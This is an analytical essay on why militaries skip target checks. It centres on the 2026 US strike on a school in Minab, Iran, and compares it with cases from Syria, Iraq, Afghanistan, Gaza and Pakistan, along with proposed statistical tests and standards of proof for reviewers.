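The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, maintains a database of numbered possible targets. US Central Command, which ran the American side of the campaign, used the department's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the mistake to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

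In 2019 an American analyst noted that the building was a school, but the note was in a system that was not connected to the one used for the target list. Bloomberg reported this failure, and The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it alongside the flaws in the DIA's databases. The agency oversees both an old database, MIDB, and its intended replacement, MARS, which was behind schedule. Asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but said that the agency's assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis.

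NATO's databases did not have the correct location of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but the United States had recorded the correct use of the Minab building more than six years before the strike. The planners may not have known of the note, so it is weak evidence of their motives. It is better evidence of a failure in the department, which had the information but no reliable way to get it to the people who needed it.

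Planners did not need the note to discover the mistake. They could have checked several other sources beforehand, without sending an aircraft over Iran:

| Source | What it could have told a planner | Obstacle to using it |
|---|---|---|
| Age warning on the target record | The record needed checking again | Someone had to act on the warning |
| The analyst's note from 2019 | The building was a school | It was in an unconnected system |
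| Google Earth | There was a play area by 2017 | Someone had to compare it with the record |
| The school's website | The school existed and was operating | Someone had to search for it |
| Recent military or commercial satellite images | The site had a playground, a dividing wall and possibly people outside | Someone had to request or open them |

An analyst might still have missed the playground, which is easy to spot for a reader who already knows the building was a school. But hindsight matters less here than in the Kabul strike, because the warning that the record was old came before the attack.

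Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with services such as Google Maps. A mismatch should send the record to a person for review, not remove the target automatically, because public maps can be wrong and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. The comparison would be useful even if it raised many false alarms, because there is time to check each alarm about a fixed building.

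### Warnings set aside for "expediency"

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior American commanders had received warnings about the age of the intelligence but approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Some of the intelligence was years out of date. CNN's three sources said the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

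Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. They said commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war, according to a later CNN story carried by KEYT, an American television station. The sources also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If CNN's sources are right, the system flagged the need for a check, and people with the authority to order one declined. That is unusually good evidence that someone made a choice. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation, at least for the senior commanders.

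However, the sources are anonymous and may want to shift blame away from their own offices. An intelligence official might stress that commanders ignored warnings, while a commander might stress that the agency supplied bad data. Both could be true. It is also unclear from the reporting how specific the warnings were. An alert that this record was ten years old would be much stronger evidence than a general message that many records on the list needed re-checking.

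### Maven, lost staff and a thousand targets

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a longer chain of preventable failures that included the stale data, over-reliance on Maven, cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm, and the pace of an operation that struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

Maven began as image-recognition software and is now a wider system, built by Palantir, that combines intelligence and helps staff choose and process targets. Amnesty International UK notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that the United States was using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data in the Iran operations. His statement does not show what part, if any, the software played in the strike on the school. A school can also end up on a target list because of an outdated entry, without the use of AI.

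The software could have contributed in at least two ways. It could have passed the entry along so quickly that nobody had time to question it. It could also have made the entry look more reliable, because staff may assume that a target on the screen has already passed a check, which would be automation bias rather than avoidance.

*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, adds that planners can choose which data these platforms use. The platforms can flag old data and prompt users to verify it further, including with newer images. The institute therefore considers the use of old data a preventable failure in how people set up the system. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, also puts the main blame on people, and argues that the department's target selection process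 was deeply flawed whether or not AI was part of it.

CNN's sources and Bloomberg's officials seem to disagree about how much the people involved knew. Someone who overrides a warning knows there may be a problem, while someone who trusts the software too much may not. But the two accounts could describe different people. Senior commanders may have knowingly taken the risk of waiving the re-checking for the whole list. Junior staff may then have seen a target in Maven and been unaware of the risk, because nothing showed that the re-checking had been waived.

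The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff a year before the strike. ProPublica reports that an adviser named Bryant joined a new Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm, then lost the job in the spring of 2025 as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. The programme's specialists could have done work such as comparing an old record with a public map. Central Command had warned against the cuts, so the department could foresee the danger.

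The missing staff might not have prevented this strike. A small team could not have examined every target, and senior commanders who ignored the database's warnings might have ignored the team's too. The cuts are better evidence of the department's priorities than of what caused this error.

### Whether there was time to check

The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have verified fixed targets weeks beforehand. They did not have to do it while striking a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, which is too fast to verify a building properly.

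The amount of work was not impossible either. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare one record with recent satellite images and a public map, a thousand records would take about 167 hours, or roughly a working week for four analysts. At an hour per record, the same work would take 25 analysts a week. Full vetting takes longer, but a first comparison would show which records needed it. If one of the thousand records was actually for a school with 150 people in it, and the comparison revealed this, those 167 hours would save 150 lives.

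Like the ammunition store in the earlier example, the target could not escape, and checking it put no soldier in danger, so even a small chance of finding civilians made the check worthwhile.

The best military argument for haste is that it preserves surprise. Once the first missiles land, an enemy can move ships, launchers and people out of its bases, so a force may want to strike as many sites as possible at once. This is a good reason to attack the naval base early, but it does not explain why nobody checked the buildings around the base before the war. Analysts can examine old satellite images without alerting anyone in Iran. If political leaders set the date at short notice, the final days may have been rushed, but planners could still have struck the base and left the doubtful building for later.

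On the public evidence, the urgency was self-created, resulting from the planned scale and speed of the first day and possibly from earlier decisions about databases and staff. A junior officer who received the target that morning may have had no time to check it, but the senior commanders had the warnings and could have responded by slowing down or shortening the target list.

### The UN mission's reasoning

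The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its findings on 17 September 2026, in document A/HRC/63/61. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate the repression of protests, and most of the report concerns crimes by the Iranian government. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said it drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, photographs, video and expert information. The mission also examined 75 documents from the Iranian government. It could not enter Iran, and Hossain called for further investigation.

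The investigators had good evidence about where the missiles landed and what the school looked like, but little from inside the American targeting process, because the United States did not answer the mission's requests for information.

The mission took the weapon as evidence that US forces carried out the attack. It inferred from the direct hits on the centre of the school that the school "was the intended point of impact", and had not been damaged by a stray missile or a blast from the base. The school was clearly identifiable, and there was no sign that anyone used it for military purposes. The mission therefore concluded that the attack broke the rules on distinction and precaution.

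The mission found that the failure to update the databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States acted recklessly, striking while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The mission's evidence for recklessness included public statements by American leaders. The mission took these as signs that civilian protection and the law had become lower priorities, according to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*. Early in the war, for example, Hegseth said that American forces would do without "stupid rules of engagement".

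Such statements are relevant because they may have led commanders to believe that nobody would blame them for skipping a check. But they are weak evidence that anyone recognised a risk at this site, since Hegseth could have made the same remark even if every record on the list had been accurate. The warnings that CNN's sources described would be much stronger evidence, because they concerned the reliability of the target list and reached people who approved strikes.

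The two hits on the school show that someone aimed at the building, but a planner who believed it was a military building would have aimed at it too. The interval between the hits matters only if somebody could have used it to see the result of the first and stop the second. If the second missile was already in flight when the first hit, this would have required a view of the school and a way to redirect or abort the missile. Launch times and communication records would show whether this was possible.

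### American replies

The Trump administration has neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the findings of its inquiry. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that in June Trump cited the investigation and said "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. This is consistent with the public evidence, but he was denying a deliberate attack, whereas the mission found recklessness.

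After the mission's report, the White House said that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the United States had left the council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. Neither explained how the school got on the target list. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report and said its own investigation, announced in March, was continuing.

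### Doubts about a war crime

Several lawyers question whether the mission proved its case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects its war-crimes reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks it could have said more to make its case convincing. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues more generally that this law cannot give the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians.

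One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which under Additional Protocol I covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles in Minab were aimed precisely at one building, which the planners apparently mistook for a military one. The mission can reply that the building was not a military objective, and that firing without verifying the target shows disregard for the difference between military and civilian buildings. Critics can reply that this reasoning would make many mistaken attacks indiscriminate. The Protocol also counts an indiscriminate attack among its gravest violations only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm, which would be very hard to show for someone who believed there was no school.

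Another difficulty is that the mission attributes awareness to "the US". A state can break the duty of precaution without any one person knowing all the facts, but a criminal conviction requires proof against an individual. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 knew about the school but may not have known about the strike. A senior commander may have known that records were old without having heard of Minab. The people who launched the missiles may have seen only coordinates. A court could not combine their knowledge to convict any one of them.

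A commander who approved the whole list was more likely to have approved a mistaken target than an officer who handled only one. Suppose that one old record in a thousand wrongly describes a civilian building as military. An officer who handles one such record has a 0.1 percent chance of error, while a commander who approves 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent. If one record in a hundred is wrong, the commander should expect about ten errors and can be almost certain of at least one. The prosecution could argue that this commander was aware of a substantial risk to civilians without knowing where they were. The defence could answer that some error is unavoidable in any large campaign, and that the law requires the risk to be judged for each attack. The argument for recklessness is stronger if the commander could have removed much of the risk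 with a week of routine work.

It is easier to show that the United States broke its duty of precaution. An article in Lawfare describes that duty as one of diligence, not of doing everything possible. Even this milder standard seems to require a force to act on its own warnings and read its own notes before bombing a fixed building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to the Asser Institute, a missed precaution is not itself a war crime, but it can be evidence of recklessness. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined whether the strike had violated the law and left American accountability to a second article.

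### Speed or avoidance

No public evidence shows that anyone refused to check the building for fear of learning it was a school. The word "expediency" suggests that commanders put speed first. An officer with that priority would probably have welcomed a quick check if one had been possible, even if it might have ruled out a few targets.

The word "expediency" could also cover avoidance, however. Re-checking the list would have delayed strikes and removed some targets. A commander under pressure to provide targets had both reasons to set the warnings aside, and might describe either as expediency. The two motives would have led to different decisions only if the check had been instant, because a commander who cared about speed would then have made it, while one who feared losing targets would still have refused.

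Setting aside a warning is deliberate, so it comes closer to wilful blindness than failing to ask for a drone does. But wilful blindness also requires a person to believe that the fact they avoided confirming is probably true, and learning that a record is old does not make it probable that the building is a school. For most of the people involved, the evidence fits recklessness or negligence better. Wilful blindness could fit anyone who had read the analyst's note, or who had looked at the images and then left the record unchanged.

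The records that would settle the matter are mostly in American hands:

| Missing record | What would suggest speed | What would suggest avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Every age warning on the list, and the response | Staff ignored warnings equally often for remote sites and for sites near homes | Staff ignored them more often near homes, schools and clinics |
| Messages among the commanders who set the warnings aside | They worried about the date of the attack | They worried that a check would remove targets or raise casualty estimates |
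| Access log for the 2019 note | No planner opened it | A planner opened it and did not change the target record |
| Requests for new images of the base | Staff made few requests for any fixed target | Someone cancelled or declined a look at this corner of the base |
| Maven's data settings | The same settings applied to every target | Someone switched off date warnings where civilians were likely |

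The collateral damage estimate would also help. If the people who prepared it treated the school as part of the base, they may have counted nobody inside. But if an earlier version included civilians and someone later removed them, that person would have to explain why.

An investigation limited to the Minab file could establish who approved the strike and what that person saw, but not whether commanders treated this warning differently from hundreds of others. CNN's sources described the military's initial review as fairly superficial, and the Pentagon has since raised the inquiry to a higher level. On 17 September, the Pentagon still had "nothing to announce".

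## Patterns across many strikes

Comparing many strikes can reveal patterns that the file on a single strike, such as Minab, cannot, because most honest reasons for skipping a check have little to do with what the check would find. For example, drones run short of fuel over empty desert as well as over apartment blocks.

Suppose wind swings a drone's camera off the target in one strike out of 20. A single swing means little. But if a unit's cameras swing away in 10 of its 40 strikes, wind alone is a poor explanation, because it would cause that many swings in only about one of every 50,000 sets of 40 strikes. Wind probably still caused two of the ten swings, but the reviewer could not tell which.

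### Nearly every strike as self-defence

Talon Anvil was an American strike cell, a small team that found targets in Syria and directed aircraft to them. It belonged to Task Force 9, the special operations unit that ordered the Baghuz strike. From 2014 to 2019 it worked around the clock in three shifts, at times with fewer than 20 people. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from current and former officials who spoke anonymously to the *New York Times* in 2021. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the articles.

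Early in the campaign, only high-ranking generals could approve strikes, and 74 percent of sorties came back without dropping a weapon. In late 2016, General Stephen Townsend moved that authority down to commanders on the scene. One senior official said that within Task Force 9, it effectively passed to the senior enlisted commando on shift. Offensive strikes still often required hours of drone surveillance, but self-defence strikes were exempt from most such restrictions.

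Two former task force members said that in early 2017 the cell began claiming nearly every strike was self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. The operators reasoned that an enemy 100 miles away might one day reach the front. The classified rules of engagement warned against using self-defence to get round the stricter rules for offensive strikes.

A former Air Force intelligence officer described a mission that March over Karama, a farming town that allied forces planned to attack a week later. At about 4 a.m. a Talon Anvil operator typed that all civilians had fled, that anyone left was an enemy fighter, and that the cell wanted to use up all the drone's weapons. The town seemed to be asleep. The cell ordered a self-defence strike on one building, acting on a tip that it was a training centre. The officer's team then watched women and children stagger out, and counted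 23 people dead or severely wounded. A special operations official told the newspaper that the strikes in the town killed 16 fighters and no civilians.

If the officer's account is right, nobody was under attack and the cell had days to watch the building. The self-defence label made the strike look urgent. The operators may have just wanted to move fast, so the label does not show that they feared what a longer look would reveal.

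According to the former intelligence officer, the commandos also pressed Air Force analysts to say they saw weapons or other evidence that could justify a strike, and asked for a different analyst if one did not see it. This reported habit is closer to strategic avoidance, since people who only wanted speed would have had less reason to care which answer they got.

The cell also directed drone cameras away from targets shortly before impact, according to that officer and a former task force member. Another Air Force officer, who reviewed dozens of strikes with reported civilian deaths, saw cameras jerk away as if hit by a gust, and came to think it was deliberate only after seeing it repeatedly. The decision to strike had already been made by then, so these movements are better evidence of hiding results than of refusing to check a target. They still matter to a reviewer because the missing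 footage could have shown which strikes had gone wrong.

Colleagues objected at the time. Pilots sometimes refused to bomb questionable targets in crowded areas, and some members of the cell refused to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighting. CIA officers complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the task force had hit targets in about ten incidents knowing that civilians would die. According to a former task force officer who read the inspector general's report, the inspector general found all the strikes legal.

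Air Force lawyers in Qatar kept a spreadsheet comparing the task force's reason for each self-defence strike with drone footage and other evidence. The task force appeared to be adding details that were not visible in the footage and would justify a strike, such as a man with a gun. Each mismatch alone had an innocent explanation, since a soldier on the ground might have seen a gun that the drone missed. The officers in Qatar did not think they had enough evidence to press the matter until Baghuz.

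Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. Townsend strongly denied failing to take civilian casualties seriously. A senior military official accepted that "imminent threat" was a very subjective term and that this had led to bad strikes, but said they were rare and that the cell removed people who showed poor judgment. One of the critics said that the vast majority of the cell's strikes killed only enemy fighters.

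The fullest public defence is the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) by Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force controller who had directed such strikes and later joined the civilian-harm programme that Hegseth cut. Bryant points out that gun trucks closing in on friendly troops, or artillery within range of them, are a threat even from miles away, and that ordinary approval could take hours, days or weeks. He considers the newspaper's evidence a handful of unvetted anecdotes. His examples explain why some distant strikes were properly self-defence, but not why a town was struck while its residents slept, a week before an offensive.

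The *New York Times* also found that the task force was involved in nearly one in five of the coalition's civilian casualty incidents in the region. Judging whether its strikes were unusually dangerous would require knowing its share of all strikes, because its record would be average if it called in a fifth of them.

### Planned and unplanned strikes

If haste causes most of the harm, strikes planned in advance should kill fewer civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) found that civilian casualties in Afghanistan were rare in planned strikes. Almost all the deaths occurred in unplanned ones, usually when soldiers under attack called for help or when aircraft hit insurgents on the move. The organisation examined nine strikes in detail, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which keeps a database on reparations. It also estimated that 47 airstrikes had killed 556 civilians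 between January 2006 and July 2008, but NATO and US Central Command disputed that count, according to AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008).

Human Rights Watch points to the fuller intelligence and visual identification that planned strikes allow. That explanation is consistent with a lack of time to verify targets, but the figures do not measure how much a missing check added to the danger. To measure that, a reviewer would need the number of strikes of each kind. If 95 of every 100 strikes were unplanned, they would cause about 95 percent of the deaths even if each was no more dangerous than a planned one. Unplanned strikes also tend to happen where insurgents are fighting from villages, and civilians there would be at greater risk however carefully the crew looked.

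Human Rights Watch also linked the deaths to commanders' use of air power to make up for a shortage of ground troops. A small patrol is more likely to need rescue from the air. The soldiers face a real emergency, but its urgency is partly a result of the decision to send so few of them.

### Harm when there was time to look

The American campaign against the Islamic State gives a less reassuring picture of planned strikes. The *New York Times* used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Journalists visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact point of impact and survivors or witnesses.

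| Cause of harm | Share of credible cases in the military's files | Share of cases at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4 percent | 17 percent |
| Failing to detect civilians | About 20 percent | 37 percent |

Failures to detect civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites visited. Analysts often relied on short scans for civilians, some only 11 seconds long, partly because drones were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

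Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, said that people choosing targets often face credible threats and "do not have the luxury of time", which is true of many strikes in the files. But at the sites the journalists visited, mistaken identity was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in rushed ones. In March 2017, the military struck two supposed headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, on the basis of single reports from months earlier. Commanders had chosen to wait until allied troops were entering the city, and analysts could have used those months to update the reports.

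In March 2016 the military bombed a suspected chemical weapons site in Yabisat, a neighbourhood of Mosul, after weeks of surveillance. The video showed ten children playing near the target. Officials classified them as "transient", meaning they were only passing through by day, and concluded that a night strike would not harm them. A representative of the US Agency for International Development objected that parents were unlikely to let children stray far from home, so the families probably lived there. The officials dismissed this, and three days later the strike killed 21 members of one extended family who had gathered for dinner.

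Time pressure does not explain the Yabisat strike, because officials had looked and then interpreted what they saw in a way that left the children out of the estimate. They may have believed their interpretation. The military's own review found that the strike fully complied with the law of war and that attacking at night was an extra precaution. But if the children lived there, attacking at night made their deaths more likely. A reviewer could learn more by finding every case in which officials called people near a target "transient" and checking how often anyone had watched after dark to test that label.

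The files contain only strikes that somebody suspected of harming civilians, so they cannot show how common short scans were in the rest of the campaign. If analysts made equally brief scans before most strikes that harmed no civilians, the brevity of the scans would do little to explain why some strikes went wrong. The journalists' sites were not a random sample either.

In late 2017, at the request of Defense Secretary James Mattis, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered an internal study of civilian casualties in operations from 2015 to 2017. The Cipher Brief describes its main finding as "temporary increases" in the confirmed number of civilians killed and wounded. The study also concluded that delegating approval to lower ranks was not a major factor in the increases. If so, moving decisions closer to the fighting did not by itself make checking worse, which supports Bryant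 and Townsend.

The conclusion is hard to assess because the public has seen only a redacted version of the study. Just Security considers the study too narrow to answer the main questions about why civilians died. Larry Lewis, one of its authors, said almost all his findings from analysing the assessments together had been cut, and that the study relied mainly on interviews with assessment officers. In a dissenting footnote, he and a colleague wrote that the military probably undercounts mistaken identity when it has few troops on the ground. Lewis, who has seen classified data for Syria, said the civilian casualty rate there rose significantly every year and was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. Army Times (2019) reports that the study advised the Joint Staff to consider standardising casualty reviews across regional commands. Standard reviews would also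 make it easier to compare strikes between commands.

### Where the sensors went in West Mosul

A repeated choice about how to use surveillance aircraft can explain many missing checks. *A Changing Standard of Feasibility* (Flanagan, 2021), a student article in a law journal, assesses how the American-led coalition verified targets in West Mosul and Raqqa in 2017, drawing on investigations by Amnesty International and the Center for Civilians in Conflict. In West Mosul, the coalition prioritized using its surveillance aircraft to confirm where allied forces were over checking whether civilians were present.

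Using drones to protect allied soldiers instead of watching target houses is defensible while those soldiers are advancing street by street. But a commander who preferred not to know about civilians could make the same decision. A reviewer could distinguish these motives by checking how drones were used on quiet days. If drones were free and nobody sent them to watch the houses on the next day's target list, the needs of allied troops would no longer explain why the houses went unwatched.

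Flanagan writes that in one case an Islamic State fighter entered a house where about 104 civilians were sheltering, then left through the main gate. The coalition struck the house an hour later. If an aircraft was watching, an hour would have been long enough to notice that he had gone.

Coalition sources also said that looking might not have helped, because the Islamic State packed families into basements and a drone could watch a building for hours without seeing anyone. That excuses not looking, but it doesn't justify a low estimate of civilians. Flanagan recommends that forces assume civilians are present when they are unsure, which would also stop them from benefiting from not looking.

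Flanagan argues that experience changes what the law requires, so repeating a method that keeps failing is evidence of a breach. In Kupreškić (2000), the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges similarly wrote that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful may together break the law. The amount of evidence needed is disputed, since a few failures among many successes do not necessarily show that a precaution is inadequate. Even a clear failure to learn does not reveal a motive, because staff may have rotated out before anyone wrote down what had gone wrong.

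### Estimating occupancy in Gaza without watching the house

A force's standard method can also omit a direct check of the target. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in Gaza often estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. The magazine's sources said that, to save time, the army did not watch the houses to check the figure. In December 2024 the *New York Times* similarly reported that the military had relied on a crude model based on phone use in the wider neighbourhood.

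The Israeli military said its procedures require it to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. It acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack of October 2023, but maintained that its methods complied with the law.

A model of this kind can be right on average but far too low for the homes where people are sheltering. For example, 100 homes might have five residents each. If half the people flee and the other 250 gather in 25 homes for safety, the model estimates 2.5 people in every home. The total is correct, but each occupied home holds ten people, four times the estimate. The error is even larger if some phones go undetected because their batteries are dead.

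Saving time is a weak reason not to check a house that analysts could have watched for a day. The military could have tested the model by observing a few hundred houses and comparing the results with the model's estimates. If it ran such a test, found large errors and kept the figures anyway, it would have knowingly chosen to use low estimates. If it never ran one, the case would resemble those Wolf warns about, in which error rates go unmeasured.

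### Whether a stricter rule reduced harm in Pakistan

A rule that requires more checks before strikes gives researchers a rare chance to see how much harm the lack of those checks had caused. In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced such a rule for drone strikes outside declared war zones. Officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target and that no civilians would be harmed. The previous standard was "reasonable certainty". The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

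In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) studied the rule's effect in Pakistan using strike records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Where news reports gave a range of deaths, they used the midpoint. Officials told them that the stricter standard had come into use well before the speech, and a statistical search for sudden changes in the data pointed to July 2011. They fitted one trend to the months before that date and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two at that date.

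| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 167 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Other deaths per strike | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Raman and colleagues estimate that the rule reduced civilian deaths by about 12 a month, or two per strike, and prevented about 320 deaths in all. They found no sudden change in the number of strikes or fighters killed. Judging by the totals, each strike killed nearly as many reported fighters as before. If the rule caused the fall in civilian deaths, much of the earlier harm could have been avoided without giving up most of the targets, which would weaken any claim that the earlier targets were generally too fleeting to check.

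Civilian deaths fell, but the cause is less certain. Raman and colleagues chose the date partly because deaths dropped there, so finding a drop at that date is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the date in advance. Under their most cautious calculation, a change as large as their estimate of 12 deaths a month would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. With a wider window around the date, the estimate falls to 8.5 deaths a month and the probability rises to 14 percent. They also found no sudden drop in the deaths from individual strikes, only in monthly totals and averages. They give the number of strikes as 351 in the text, but the figures in their summary add up to 430.

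Drones also improved in the same years, and by then the United States had killed many of the most dangerous leaders. Officials may have been more willing to wait, or to let a doubtful target go, because the remaining targets mattered less. Raman and colleagues also note that the targets may have changed their behaviour. The study tests whether harm fell after a stricter rule took effect, but it cannot show why officials had accepted weaker checks before.

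### What the official figures leave out

Official totals are of little help in finding patterns of this kind. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, named after the Pentagon's new title, counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025. All of them were in Yemen, in three air strikes in April:

- Sanaa, 6 April: five killed and 25 injured
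- the port of Ras Isa, 17 April: 80 killed and 171 injured
- near Saada, 28 April: 68 killed and 47 injured

The description of the Saada strike reverses its two figures, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. If that version is correct, the year's total is 132 killed and 264 injured.

On 1 February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, so the count may rise. The units involved interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the three sites, because the areas were contested. The report does not give casualty estimates from before the strikes, the length of time anyone watched the targets, or the number of strikes that harmed nobody. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the attackers checked these three strikes, which killed many civilians, less carefully than the rest.

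### Tests for a reviewer with full data

An inspector with access to every file could test the predictions from the value-of-information model directly. Four tests would be especially useful.

**Estimates just below an approval limit.** Suppose a strike needs a general's approval if analysts expect five or more civilian deaths. If nobody adjusts the figures, the number of strikes should decline fairly smoothly as the estimate rises, for example from 60 at three deaths to about 50 at four and 42 at five. If the inspector finds 80 strikes at four and only 12 at five, about 30 estimates were probably lowered from five to four.

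That could be good practice, since the limit is meant to encourage smaller bombs and strikes at quieter hours. The worksheets should show whether analysts changed the attack or only the inputs to the estimate. Later casualty counts can also help. If strikes with an estimate of three killed about three people on average, but strikes with an estimate of four killed nine, the second group's estimates were too low. Standard occupancy tables can also produce clusters, because they give many buildings the same number. If headquarters raised the limit to ten, a cluster caused by the limit would move with it, while one caused by the tables would stay where it was.

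The inspector would test whether officers looked less often where more civilians were likely, such as when homes were close, by comparing targets with the same risk of escape, the same danger to troops and the same sensors nearby. The estimate of likely civilians has to come from something recorded before the look, such as an old population map, because a look changes the estimate.

The data must also include planned strikes that officers called off. In the invented example below, officers take a second look at the same share of targets, 70 percent, near homes and elsewhere. They find civilians more often near homes and call off more strikes there.

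| | Near homes | In open country |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed targets | 100 | 100 |
| Targets that officers looked at again | 70 | 70 |
| Strikes cancelled after the look | 35 | 7 |
| Strikes carried out after a look | 35 | 63 |
| Strikes carried out without a look | 30 | 30 |
| Share of completed strikes that had a look | 54 percent | 68 percent |

Officers looked as often near homes as elsewhere, and the looks near homes saved lives because some strikes were then called off. An inspector who had only the completed strikes would miss those looks and wrongly conclude that officers avoided looking near homes.

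If the share of strikes labelled as self-defence rises from 30 to 80 percent within a month or two of a change in the rules, either the fighting changed or the labelling did. To find out which, the inspector could compare the labels with records that the strike cell did not write, such as allied units' reports of incoming fire, the distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops, and the time between spotting the target and striking it. If the typical self-defence strike used to hit a target two kilometres from friendly troops within ten minutes of spotting it, and now hits one 30 kilometres away after two hours, the label no longer describes the same situation.

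**Units that face similar targets.** Some crews may look far less often than others do in the same circumstances. Talon Anvil would have suited a test for this because its operators rotated roughly every four months while the cell's work continued, so an inspector could have compared successive crews during the same phase of the campaign. Even if 40 crews behave identically, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will flag about two of them by chance, so the inspector should check whether a flagged crew still stands out in new data.

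### Harder missions, selective reporting and changing tactics

A difference between units or places can have an innocent cause even when the numbers are large. Suppose a city unit has 100 fixed targets and 300 fleeting ones, while a rural unit has 300 fixed targets and 100 fleeting ones. Both check 70 percent of fixed targets and 20 percent of fleeting ones, yet the city unit checks 33 percent of its targets overall and the rural unit 58 percent. Comparing fixed targets only with fixed targets removes the difference. This does not help if units use the label "fleeting" as an excuse for not checking, so the inspector needs an independent record of whether each target could move.

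Casualty reports can mislead in the opposite direction. A strike in a city with phones and local journalists is much more likely to produce an allegation than one in a remote valley. After the Taliban returned to power, the *New York Times* visited 15 households in Barang, a hamlet in southern Afghanistan, and found that they had lost an average of five civilian members each, mostly to air strikes. None of the incidents appeared in Pentagon press releases, and UN counts included few of them. A unit operating in such places would seem to have an excellent record. Tests based on requests for drones, or on estimates made before a strike, avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone reporting deaths.

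Deaths per strike could also rise sharply because enemies and civilians adapted, even if officers checked as often as before. In Mosul and Raqqa, the Islamic State forced families into buildings it was using, and neighbours gathered in one house for protection as the fighting came closer. The best comparison is therefore between units in the same city in the same weeks. A force that kept using the same population tables after its own reviews had described this behaviour would have a harder time blaming the enemy for the errors.

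### Whether anyone has run the tests

None of the studies above ran any of these tests in full. The study of Pakistan examined what happened after a change in the rules, but it had no data on what officials had checked or how long they had to decide. The *New York Times* had files on individual decisions, but many details were redacted, including how many men, women and children observers had counted in one building before a strike. The files also left out every strike that drew no complaint.

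The Air Force lawyers' spreadsheet came closest to testing whether strikes labeled urgent were in fact urgent, because it compared the task force's stated reasons with footage that others had recorded. It has not been published, so outsiders do not know how many strikes it covered, how the lawyers chose them, or how often the stated reasons matched the footage.

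## Who must prove what, and how strongly

The Air Force lawyers in Qatar did not think their spreadsheet was strong enough evidence to press the matter. Whether they were right depends on what they would have used it for. Mismatches between a strike cell's stated reasons and its video might justify an investigation or a payment to survivors but fall far short of the proof needed to convict anyone.

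Every forum has a standard of proof, which is how sure it must be before it makes a finding, and a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence doesn't meet that standard. The burden is especially important when nobody checked a target, because the attacker usually holds nearly all the records.

| Forum | Standard of proof | Who bears the burden | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
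| Internal military inquiry | In the US Army, the greater weight of the evidence | Nobody formally; an officer gathers the facts | The best, including classified files |
| Civilian-harm assessment | In the US, more likely than not | In practice, often the people who report the harm | The force's own logs and video |
| UN fact-finding | Reasonable grounds to believe | The investigators | Witnesses, satellite images and public sources; no power to compel a state |
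| European Court of Human Rights | Beyond reasonable doubt, but inferences can suffice | The applicant at first, then sometimes the state | States must supply records, but the court cannot seize them |
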